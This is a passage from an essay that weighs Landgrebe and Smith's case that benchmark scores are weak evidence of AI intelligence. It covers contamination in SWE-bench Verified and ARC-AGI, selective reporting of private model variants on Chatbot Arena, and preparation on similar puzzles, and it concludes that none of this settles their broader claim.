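Landgrebe and Smith think benchmark scores are poor evidence of intelligence, mainly because of *contamination*, which occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. A model can then score well through memorization.

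Their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models had reached about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

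Remembered solutions inflate a model's score, but some of the faulty tests lowered scores by rejecting programs that worked. The audit therefore shows that the score was unreliable, but not that the models' true ability was much lower. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, on which leading models scored only about 23% at its release. They point out that its problems are longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the difference.

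When researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is difficult without having seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best result. That practice raises scores even if the versions are equally good. If ten identical versions each have a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

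ARC Prize found signs of contamination in its older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, which give each colour a number. While checking Google's Gemini 3, testers noticed that the model used the right numbers for the colours without having been given them. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a subtler problem, in which a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. The model may then do well on the hidden puzzles because it has practised on something similar to each of them.

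Contamination in the simple sense can't explain the new proofs, since nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to remember. The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how a developer might get a helpful idea before the public does, but turning an idea into a finished proof takes much more work. Memory can't explain the scores on ARC-AGI-3 either. ARC Prize hides the games it uses for scoring, which it says makes them impossible to memorise. Testing a company's model over the internet carries a small risk of leaks, but leaks would not easily explain why one model's score on the same games varied between 17.5% and 99.9% depending on its settings.

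Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. OpenAI and its competitors knew the format from March and had a strong incentive to prepare for it. The foundation made the hidden games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of such preparation, but outsiders can't tell how much the companies did. Even if the models had practised a great deal, they had to apply what they learned to games with unfamiliar rules, which Landgrebe and Smith had predicted models would fail to do.

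Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks don't prove that machines can't be intelligent. Their stronger argument is about open-ended settings where the rules themselves change, unlike those of a proof or a puzzle game. They say that AI-written code that ignores a system's wider design raises maintenance costs and has led to outages, citing those at Amazon in March 2026. They also accept that language models are very effective at programming when people carefully review the results. A proper test of their claim would leave a model in one job for months without that review, while its colleagues, tools and instructions changed, and compare its mistakes with those of a person hired on the same day.
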